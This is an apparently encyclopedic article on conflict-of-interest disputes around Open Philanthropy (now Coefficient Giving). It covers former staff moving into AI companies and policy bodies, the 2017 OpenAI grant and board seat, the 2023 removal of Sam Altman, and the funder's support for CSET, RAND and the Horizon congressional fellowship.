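# Former Open Philanthropy staff in AI companies and AI policy, and the dispute over conflicts of interest

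## The funder, the people who moved, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Open Philanthropy is an American organisation that advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Since 2015 it has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Over the same period, several of its staff and advisers have taken posts at AI companies, on the boards and trusts that oversee those companies, and at research organisations that advise governments about them. Its founding donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave money to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and invested in its rival Anthropic.

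Critics in the press, in government and among effective altruists say these ties are conflicts of interest, and some describe a coordinated network. Open Philanthropy's standing answer, in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, is that its grant investigators sometimes know potential grantees personally, and that ruling out every such grant would force it to "pass over some of our best chances at impact".

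Effective altruism, which comes up throughout the dispute, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Many of its members prioritize the risk of an AI catastrophe. The funder developed alongside the movement and still pays for much of its infrastructure, although its chief executive, Alexander Berger, now says the label carries "a lot of baggage".

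### From GiveWell project to Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Tuna, had a fortune to give away but had not decided where it should go. Tuna recalls in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that most people told them to follow their passions, which did not help them much. They set up a foundation, Good Ventures, but hired no staff for it, and it still has none. They started a joint project with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky had co-founded. That project became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Because the separation was slow, press accounts disagree about when the funder launched. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, gives 2011, while Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic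 hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, give 2017. Tuna still sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on the funder's.

Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, but most of them work for two entities that make no grants. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the sources of the money as the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds, a public charity and a "social welfare" organisation, a US tax category that allows more lobbying than a charity may do. Tuna chairs the boards of both staff entities, and Moskovitz and Berger sit on both. In 2025 Tuna and Moskovitz accounted for most of the grantmaking and covered the operating costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. A private interest can therefore affect a grant through the person who recommends it or through the donors who pay for it.

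The funder's giving has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving (2025), in the press release on its new name, reported more than $4 billion in giving since 2014. By September 2026 Smith put the total at $7 billion, with about $2 billion expected for 2026. The new name was meant to mark a change in who provides the money. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that the funder directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. That is a real change from a few years earlier, but roughly four-fifths of the money still came from the founding couple.

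Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports the funder's spending on technical AI safety, security and field-building: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion on track for 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. It is unclear from the description whether these figures include AI policy grants. Compared with the funder's overall totals, this work grew from about a third of its giving to about half in one year. The largest single AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

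Part of this money pays for people to move. Tuna lists a "talent pipeline" for government, civil society and academia among the three aims of the AI programme. Berger told Smith that the experts whom philanthropy supports today are the kind of people regulators could hire later. The funder also supports moves out of AI companies. Its Project Tailwind programme looks for founders of new safety organisations, and the funder thinks many of the best candidates now work at the leading AI companies. So when a former grantmaker joins a company or an agency, the funder may see a success and a critic may see evidence of capture, and both may be right.

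### Who left, and for where

Six former employees have taken posts that bear on the dispute.

| Person | Role at the funder | Destination | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder; chief executive, later co-chief executive; director of AI strategy | Carnegie Endowment, then Anthropic | Anthropic from January 2025 |
| Helen Toner | Senior research analyst | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET); also OpenAI's board | CSET by June 2019; OpenAI board September 2021 to November 2023 |
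| Joe Carlsmith | Researcher, later head of the Worldview Investigations team | Anthropic | Funder from early 2019; Anthropic from November 2025 |
| Zach Robinson | Chief of staff | Effective Ventures US, then Centre for Effective Altruism; also Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustee from 2023 to January 2026 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Head of the technical AI safety programme | METR | Funder until at least 2025; METR afterwards |
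| Jacob Trefethen | Managing director, Global Health & Wellbeing | OpenAI Foundation | Moved between December 2025 and September 2026 |

Only Karnofsky and Carlsmith went to work for an AI company. Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* lists Karnofsky's posts in order: GiveWell, Open Philanthropy, visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then Anthropic, where he works on the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Anthropic did not announce the hire but confirmed it when Mathews and Goldman asked. Karnofsky had earlier sat on OpenAI's board, from 2017 to 2021, but he did so while running Open Philanthropy, so that case differs from a departure. Carlsmith announced his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* and went to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

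Trefethen comes close to being a third. He joined the nonprofit that controls OpenAI to lead its work on AI for preventing and treating disease. But he worked on global health at the funder, so his case does not fit the usual story of AI safety people moving into AI companies. A Coefficient Giving newsletter from December 2025 still had him in his global health job, talking about the history of vaccines.

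CSET's *Helen Toner* records that Toner advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and later joined CSET, a Georgetown University think tank launched with Open Philanthropy's money. In between, she spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI, according to the biography she gave the USCC, a US government commission on relations with China. OpenAI (2021) described her as CSET's director of strategy when it announced her appointment to its board. LittleSis' *Helen Toner had a position (Member, Board of Directors) at OpenAi, Inc*, an entry in a public database of influential people, lists 29 November 2023 as the end of her board seat. She had left Open Philanthropy years before she joined the board, but CSET, her employer at the time, was an Open Philanthropy grantee.

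The other two never joined an AI company's staff. Cotra works on risk assessment at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's page *Ajeya Cotra* lists her earlier posts at the funder. Robinson went to run effective altruism organisations. His link to the industry was a seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic (2026) announced the end of his term in January 2026 and said that trustees hold no financial stake in the company.

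Critics' lists of "Open Philanthropy people" tend to be longer because they mix these alumni with people who never left and people who were never on the staff. Luke Muehlhauser is one of those who never left. According to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, he has worked for the funder since 2015 and now runs its grantmaking on AI governance. He has held a seat on Anthropic's board while working there. In 2026 he and a colleague, Catherine Brewer, recommended a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. His board seat raises a question about having duties to two organizations at the same time, which does not arise when someone leaves the funder.

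Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Paul Christiano were advisers. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and then went to work on AI testing for the US government. On 9 September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation specifies that he has a full seat on its own board and is a non-voting observer on the company's. He remains a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. His private interest and public duty have little to do with Open Philanthropy, even though his name appears in the same lists.

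Jason Matheny was a grantee. He founded CSET with the funder's money, which gave him a reason to stay on good terms with it but no say over its grants.

These four, along with Karnofsky, Toner, Carlsmith, Robinson and Cotra, make nine well-known cases. Five of the nine are alumni in the strict sense, or six of ten counting Trefethen, who moved more recently.

These six cases show that people do make such moves, but not how common the moves are, which would require a count of everyone who left the funder and where they went. Six would be 30 per cent of leavers if 20 people had left in total, but 3 per cent if 200 had. The list is also biased towards people who moved into AI, because a former employee becomes a well-known case by taking a prominent post there, while those who go elsewhere attract no articles. Anna Weldon, for instance, ran internal operations at Open Philanthropy, then became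 chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and is now chief of staff at GiveWell, according to GiveWell's *Our People*.

### What the funder counts as a conflict

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* defines a conflict of interest as a clash, "actual or perceived", between a person's private interests and their official duties at the funder. Elsewhere the policy adds "potential" conflicts. It does not define the three words separately, but their ordinary meanings are clear enough, and none implies wrongdoing. A grant investigator has an actual conflict if she is assessing a proposal from her husband's employer. The conflict is potential if the employer works in her field but has not yet applied. An investigator has a perceived conflict if his old employer applies years after he cut all ties with it, because a rejected rival has some reason to wonder about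 his judgement, even though it may be sound.

Open Philanthropy's earlier *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, still online in 2025, also sorted conflicts by how long they last. A situational conflict comes from a single event or transaction, such as a grantee paying for a staff member to attend a conference when it does not pay for other guests. A relational conflict is ongoing, such as when a staff member's spouse is an executive at a grantee. The current version drops this distinction, but it is still useful here because nearly all the disputed cases are relational, and a single disclosure does not resolve a conflict that lasts for years.

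The procedure is much the same in both versions. Investigators keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, mentors, past employers and financial interests that overlap with their grants, and update it at least once a year. The funder's lawyers review the list and choose a remedy, which may be telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the grant. Disclosure, the mildest remedy, has reached fewer people since the funder sped up its grantmaking in 2026, because a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator.

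The definition is also narrower than the public argument. It covers "team members", and the public summary of the policy doesn't mention the donors' investments, although one of the critics' main complaints is that Moskovitz and Tuna have money in Anthropic.

### Four kinds of tie and their remedies

Personal ties are the hardest to remove. An employer can't tell someone to end a marriage or a friendship, so the person has to disclose the tie or let somebody else make the decision. The best-known example is Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of Dario Amodei.

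Financial interests are easier to deal with in principle. The owner can sell, or an employer can restrict trading. The funder forbids its staff to trade in companies on a restricted list or to trade on confidential information, and trustees of Anthropic's trust are not allowed to hold any stake in the company. In practice, financial and family ties often occur together. When Karnofsky was an unpaid adviser to METR, METR's *Holden Karnofsky* disclosed the marriage and a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. Karnofsky has since confirmed her equity in both companies on an effective altruism forum but declined to give the amount, saying that readers did not need it to judge his statements. That is only partly persuasive, because readers who know about the stake can tell in which direction it might bias him but not how strongly.

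A grantmaker who sits on an organisation's board owes it loyalty and confidentiality, but also owes the funder candid judgement about it. Disclosing this conflict does not remove it, and recusal from every relevant decision would defeat the purpose of having the seat. The current policy therefore discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests that they attend as observers or send detailed feedback instead. The 2025 summary did not include this guidance. Under the current policy, Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board would have needed a special justification, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit and the seat came with a $30 million grant (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The guidance on boards covers only nonprofits, so a board seat at a company such as Anthropic would go through the general procedure for other conflicts.

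The policy handles jobs that staff take after leaving least well. Under its definition, someone who has left has no conflict because they no longer have official duties at the funder. But a grantmaker might favour an organisation in the months before leaving because it could become their employer. To limit this risk, governments require officials to disclose job talks, step out of decisions about the prospective employer, and sometimes wait a year or more before taking certain work. The funder's disclosure list names prior employers but not prospective ones, which fall under a catch-all for any other interest that may cause a conflict. A waiting period would reduce the risk further, but it would also slow the movement of AI safety specialists into companies and agencies, which the funder spends money to encourage.

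## The 2017 OpenAI grant, the board seat and the end of routine public disclosure

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab little more than a year old. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board. Much of the later argument about Open Philanthropy's conflicts of interest starts with this grant.

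### A partnership more than a donation

Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the grant's benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Funding OpenAI's research was not the main aim. Karnofsky planned to visit the office about once a week and expected to argue for more alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their makers intend), serious analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

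Open Philanthropy's case for the grant rested on a guess that, if AI that could transform society arrived within 20 years, the leading labs would have far more influence over it than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It looked for labs that were explicitly trying to build such AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind, a London lab owned by Google, seemed to fit best. It thought that working closely with one of them could increase safety research inside the lab and make the subject more respectable elsewhere. OpenAI had at first stressed distributing AI broadly, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreements with OpenAI, though it would not have been surprised by new ones.

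The OpenAI grant was large for the field. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* that they remained sceptical of MIRI's research but had received a very positive review of one piece of it from a respected outside researcher. They aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. OpenAI depended much less on Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2024) reported, using OpenAI's own figures, that as a nonprofit OpenAI raised under $45 million from Elon Musk, one of its founders, and over $90 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy's grant was a little over a fifth of that total.

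The gap makes sense if the funder valued having a say at a leading lab more than any particular piece of research. But an outside expert can check a research result, as one did for MIRI, much more easily than a funder's judgement that a lab's leaders share its values and will listen to it. Friendship and family ties can easily distort such a judgement.

### Housemates, an engagement and an investment

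Open Philanthropy disclosed its ties to OpenAI in two sentences at the end of its account. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later worked at OpenAI.

The advisory roles may matter more than the shared house that people remember. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Those two may have stayed out of that discussion, or other advisers may have given the same answer. The choice was debatable at the time, since Google Brain and Facebook's AI lab were both older than OpenAI and also had top researchers.

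Open Philanthropy staff visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders, consulted other labs and safety organisations, and let OpenAI staff read the grant write-up before publication. Open Philanthropy named Nick Beckstead as the investigator of the MIRI grant but did not name one for the OpenAI grant. Nothing published shows whether Karnofsky investigated the OpenAI grant himself, whether he recused himself from the decision, who gave final approval, or whether anyone without ties to OpenAI reviewed the case for it.

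Open Philanthropy seems to have wanted the deal at least as much as OpenAI did. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the larger grant. Moskovitz later recalled on the Effective Altruism Forum that Sam Altman, who led OpenAI, had been relaxed about the board seat and had not pushed it.

Altman and Moskovitz also had a business tie. In March 2016, a year before the grant, Altman led a $50 million investment round in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, according to Asana's *Raising $50M* (2016). Open Philanthropy's disclosure covered Karnofsky's ties but left out this one, which a reader in 2017 would have wanted to know about. The investment is weak evidence that the grant was a returned favour, because the grant did not raise the value of Altman's shares in Asana, and OpenAI was a nonprofit. Still, it gave Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's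 two main donors, a reason to think well of Altman.

### Disclosure moves inside

In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing its investigators' relationships with grantees. It also removed most of the old statements from its website. It kept a few, including the one about OpenAI, where people had already discussed the ties elsewhere or where the ties were important to the basic case for a grant. Since then, investigators have disclosed their relationships internally to the people who approve grants. Open Philanthropy explained that some of the public statements seemed to "unnecessarily infringe on the privacy of our staff and grantees".

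The concern for privacy has some force, since the OpenAI statement made public who lived with whom and who was engaged. But the funder could have disclosed that an investigator had a close personal tie to a grantee's staff, and that an independent reviewer had checked the grant, without naming anyone or describing the tie. Outsiders would then have known how often such conflicts came up and what the funder did about them, instead of having to trust the internal process.

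That process has become more formal, and by 2025 it included the disclosure lists and the legal review. Open Philanthropy said it chose a remedy based on how intense the conflict was, how great the risk of bias or perceived unfairness was, and whether another suitable reviewer was available. Failing to disclose a conflict could count against an investigator's performance. Coefficient Giving's 2026 rules keep these steps and add the advice against serving on nonprofit boards.

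Under the 2026 rules, Karnofsky would have had to list his fiancée and close friends if he had been the investigator for the OpenAI grant. Otherwise, he would still have supervised the investigator. Under the 2025 summary, this was a conflict when the money was going to a friend or partner. Given the grant's size and the number of ties, the lawyers would probably have wanted more than a note to the other approvers. But an independent reviewer on the staff would have worked for Karnofsky, and the lawyers settle such cases "in consultation with leadership", which in 2017 meant him. The public summary has no separate procedure for a conflict at the top, so somebody outside the staff, or Tuna and Moskovitz themselves, would have had to decide.

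The rules might not cover some other ties at all. The summary does not mention outside advisers who work for a grantee, so Amodei and Christiano might not have to declare anything. Nor does it mention the donors' interests, so Asana would be left out too. Although the rules are now stricter for investigators, the public would learn less than it did in 2017, because the two sentences on Karnofsky's household would by default stay internal.

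### The argument over the grant's effect

Critics' more basic complaint, beyond favouritism, was that the grant made AI more dangerous. Within weeks of the announcement, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that Open Philanthropy had given the money "to buy a seat" and that the lab was harmful whichever way its research turned out. If OpenAI was on the path to superhuman AI, he wrote, it would turn DeepMind's comfortable lead into a race, and labs in a race skip safety checks. If not, it would draw money, talent and attention away from groups working on the long-term problem. The grant was larger than the funder's recent grants to four such groups combined, and it would also take up Karnofsky's time.

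Hoffman's readers disputed the first half of the argument. They pointed out that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already had strong labs, so OpenAI had not created a two-sided race. One thought that DeepMind's victory over a Korean Go champion in 2016 had done far more to increase competition in Asia. Hoffman granted that he might have overrated DeepMind's lead, and said that Open Philanthropy seemed to have made the same mistake. The point about Karnofsky's time is harder to answer, but Open Philanthropy would say that it was paying for this use of his time.

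The best-known defence of the grant is that OpenAI would have existed anyway. It appears on the Effective Altruism Forum under the label "anonymous", but a mirror of the site shows that Moskovitz wrote it. After reviewing communications from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". OpenAI had already been running for over a year, so this is true but does not settle much. His more useful claim is that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm. If so, the grant delayed OpenAI's commercialisation, and Moskovitz hoped that taking part had slowed AI development on balance. The grant could equally have kept OpenAI funded while it made the discoveries that later attracted investors.

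Another forum user argued for this second possibility by comparing frontier research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, where one ball in a hundred is a model impressive enough to win over a major investor. With the roughly $135 million that OpenAI raised as a nonprofit, its chance of drawing at least one such model would be 74 per cent. Without Open Philanthropy's $30 million, it would be 65 per cent. The odds are invented, but the example shows how a grant could matter even if nobody could identify a result it paid for.

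The model assumes that OpenAI could not have replaced the money. A defender of the grant replied that a promising lab could have raised $30 million on worse terms, or drawn on its founders' promise of up to $1 billion. The promise only weakly supports that argument, because Musk gave less than $45 million after writing that he would cover whatever others did not provide.

Several people on both sides thought that the grant's effect on careers mattered more than the money. Open Philanthropy's partnership made OpenAI look like a respectable place to work to people worried about AI risk, and some of those who went there made its models more capable. One user, who thought the grant was probably Open Philanthropy's best, still guessed that staff worried about AI risk had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but added that most of them would have joined or stayed at OpenAI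 without the grant.

Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally each year and in more depth after three years, to assess whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing AI risk and whether the partnership was helping it become one. No such review has appeared, and forum users who looked for one found nothing. Open Philanthropy also made no further grant to OpenAI. Some readers concluded that the funder had privately judged the partnership a failure, but OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm in 2019 and no longer needed donations, which explains the lack of a renewal just as well.

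Little is publicly known about what Karnofsky achieved on the board, either. Moskovitz was not sure what he could legally share, and said only that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda. Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster AI progress was bad, other things being equal, but that OpenAI had also set some important precedents and that its overall effect was "highly debatable". A director's duty of confidentiality may prevent him from saying more. That duty also means the funder cannot show anyone evidence of the influence it used to justify what was then its largest AI grant.

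### From Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped start Anthropic. Toner joined the board that September.

As Open Philanthropy described the 2017 agreement, Karnofsky himself would join OpenAI's board. No published document gives Open Philanthropy the right to name his successor or shows him choosing one. Some forum users assumed that Open Philanthropy had bought a permanent seat and passed it from Karnofsky to Toner, while others believed that the formal arrangement had ended when he left. Karnofsky may well have recommended Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst whose work he knew, but that is a guess. Her job at CSET still gave her an indirect link to the funder.

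### The removal of Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". After an outcry from staff he returned within days, and Toner left the board.

Many people blamed effective altruism for Altman's dismissal. Toner had worked for the movement's largest funder, and another director, Tasha McCauley, sat on the board of Effective Ventures in the UK, a charity that runs effective altruist projects. But they were only two of the six directors, and they needed the votes of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. D'Angelo was linked to Moskovitz through Asana, having been on its board from the start, but so was Altman, who had led its funding round.

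Toner said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out after she co-wrote a paper critical of OpenAI.

Several of those involved later testified in the lawsuit Musk filed against OpenAI in 2024. Musk accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the jury in Oakland heard from both Toner and McCauley, Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley's testimony supports part of Toner's story. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman had falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner gone.

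Some of the complaints about Altman came from people without ties to effective altruism. Sutskever had been weighing his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* covers a memo about Altman that Sutskever prepared for D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

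Safety did play a part, since one of the directors' worries was how OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India. A director who fears an AI catastrophe may take such a lapse more seriously than others would, so the movement's ideas probably influenced how Toner and McCauley judged Altman. The testimony gives much less support to the idea that the movement planned his removal.

Sutskever also testified in his deposition that, in the days after the dismissal, the board held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reported his claim that Anthropic was at first excited by the idea. Sutskever said that he was very unhappy about it, that the other directors were far more supportive, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner was a former Open Philanthropy analyst, and Daniela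 Amodei, Anthropic's president, was married to her former boss there.

In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner called part of this account false. She denied bringing about the call and disputed his memory of the other directors' views. Nobody has published a record that would settle the matter. Both accept that there was a call, but it took place after the board had dismissed Altman and the company was in crisis, so it is weak evidence of why the directors dismissed him.

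*Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Murati and Sutskever at the trial to attack Altman's honesty. According to DW, they also quoted a former director's accusation that Altman had fostered a "toxic culture of lying". In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not show whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

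The episode reopened effective altruists' argument about the grant. Critics said that a seat was worth little if the board could not make its most important decision last. A defender replied that prediction markets had given Altman's removal a real chance of lasting, and that the same critics would have praised the grant if it had lasted. Both sides treated Toner's vote as a result of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, but nobody has shown that the grant explains why she was on the board.

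## Think tanks, congressional fellows and the charge of a hidden network, 2019 to 2026

The Washington side of the dispute begins with CSET, the Georgetown think tank where Toner worked while she sat on OpenAI's board. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy announced its backing for CSET in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019). Over the next few years it also funded the RAND Corporation, a much older think tank that advises the US government, and set up a fellowship that placed technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Politico connected these efforts in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and critics have drawn on its reporting ever since.

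### The money for CSET and RAND

CSET started with $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Matheny, its first director, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. He later oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, then became chief executive of RAND, where Open Philanthropy backed him again. Open Philanthropy had been impressed by his work in all three earlier jobs, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.

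| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launch | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further support | Politico |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training programme and research fund | Good Ventures |
| May 2023 | RAND | $14 million | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
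| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Policy training programme and research fund | Good Ventures |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Training, graduate school, China centre, research fund | Good Ventures |

The six RAND gifts total $41 million, though Politico put the biosecurity gift at $10 million. Matheny could spend all of the money at his discretion, so Open Philanthropy had little say over particular projects. That supports RAND's claim to independence. But the arrangement also relied on Open Philanthropy's confidence in one man, who in September 2023 joined the trust that oversees Anthropic.

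CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding, according to Politico. It also had other donors. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $2 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity in November 2019, far less than Open Philanthropy's $97 million.

Toner is the clearest case of an Open Philanthropy employee who moved to CSET. Others moved between grantees. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) reports that Remco Zwetsloot and a colleague worked at CSET before running the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that took over the fellowship, and that Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

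### How the fellowship worked

Open Philanthropy first ran the fellowship under its own name. In a call for applicants that closed in September 2021, it sought people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and did not require policy experience. Successful applicants would get a few weeks of training and then help finding a host, which could be a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. The host chose whether to take the fellow but did not have to pay the salary. Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly through scholarship grants and others through a think tank or partner organisation. Fellows in Congress could expect to brief members, prepare hearings and help with "drafting legislation".

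Many congressional offices wanted such people. TechCongress, a similar programme, received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. In 2019, about 100 offices wanted one of the 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

Open Philanthropy listed 15 people in the first class, in 2022. Ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress. One of the two in Congress went to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI legislation.

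Horizon became a separate nonprofit that year. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows, and Good Ventures gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. By November 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the departments of defence and commerce. Both Politico and the Examiner cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets a nonprofit pay people who work in government. Nobody has shown that the arrangement is illegal, so the argument is about whether it is wise and open enough.

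### Politico's investigation

Politico found more than a dozen fellows in Washington, including some in the offices of three senators who worked closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that develop advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI. They worked for two of the three senators working with Schumer.

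Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended the same forum, thought the network's interest in speculative dangers would lead to rules "fundamentally inappropriate" for existing problems such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would probably make one serious attempt at AI legislation before losing interest, so time spent on extinction would leave less for current harms. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts could and should study both at once. That is true of analysts, but Venkatasubramanian was concerned about the attention of legislators.

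Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and called Horizon's placements "a conflict of interest". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that routing the money through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide its source. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy fellows through a foundation that was independent only on paper.

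Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, choose offices for its fellows or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which even then "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement". The 2021 call for applicants makes Levine's statement harder to accept. According to the call, "we" would review applications and introduce fellows to hiring managers, and any renewal needed Open Philanthropy's agreement. The "we" may have meant the consultants, but an applicant would have taken it to mean Open Philanthropy.

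Politico also found a recruitment document, last updated in August 2022, that invited applications from people who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It also promised to value ideological diversity and did not ask for any particular worldview. Horizon's later fellowship page does not include the wording about shared interests. The recruitment document shows that the programme selected for interest in a subject, which is weaker than a test of belief but will still tend to attract people who take catastrophic risk seriously.

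The first class partly supports both sides. Three members had worked at research centres known for studying existential or other extreme risks. But another, Krystal Jackson, had organised for Data for Black Lives, one of the groups that later held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights as a counterweight to Open Philanthropy's network. Michael Yang had studied algorithmic fairness and went to work on equity at the Center for Democracy and Technology. Raji's description of the network as "so homogenous in their ideology" does not fit these two well.

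### The argument about regulatory capture

Some critics also suspected that the network would help the leading AI companies. Their argument requires four claims to be true: that the funder and its donors have ties to those companies, that a licensing law would protect the companies from competition, that people the funder supports pushed for such a law, and that legislators did not know about this support.

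Both sides accept that the ties exist but disagree about whether they give anyone a motive. Levine pointed out that the OpenAI grant bought no equity and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, though he sat on its board. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. If he keeps the promise, his foundation will have more to spend when Anthropic does well, though he will not become richer.

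Whether licensing would help the leading companies depends mostly on how the law is written. Raji expected that only a few companies could meet the requirements. Levine argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would instead burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and leave start-ups alone, because start-ups build less dangerous systems. Venkatasubramanian answered that any limit on who may work on risky AI would favor today's leading companies.

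Both could be right about different rivals. In an invented example, a licence costs $10 million in tests, security and legal work, and is required only for models that cost at least $100 million to train. A small start-up training models below that threshold would pay nothing. A leading lab with a $1 billion training budget would spend 1 per cent of it on the licence, while a challenger with a $100 million budget would spend 10 per cent. Levine's point holds for the start-up, but the licence would still protect the leading lab from its most serious competitor.

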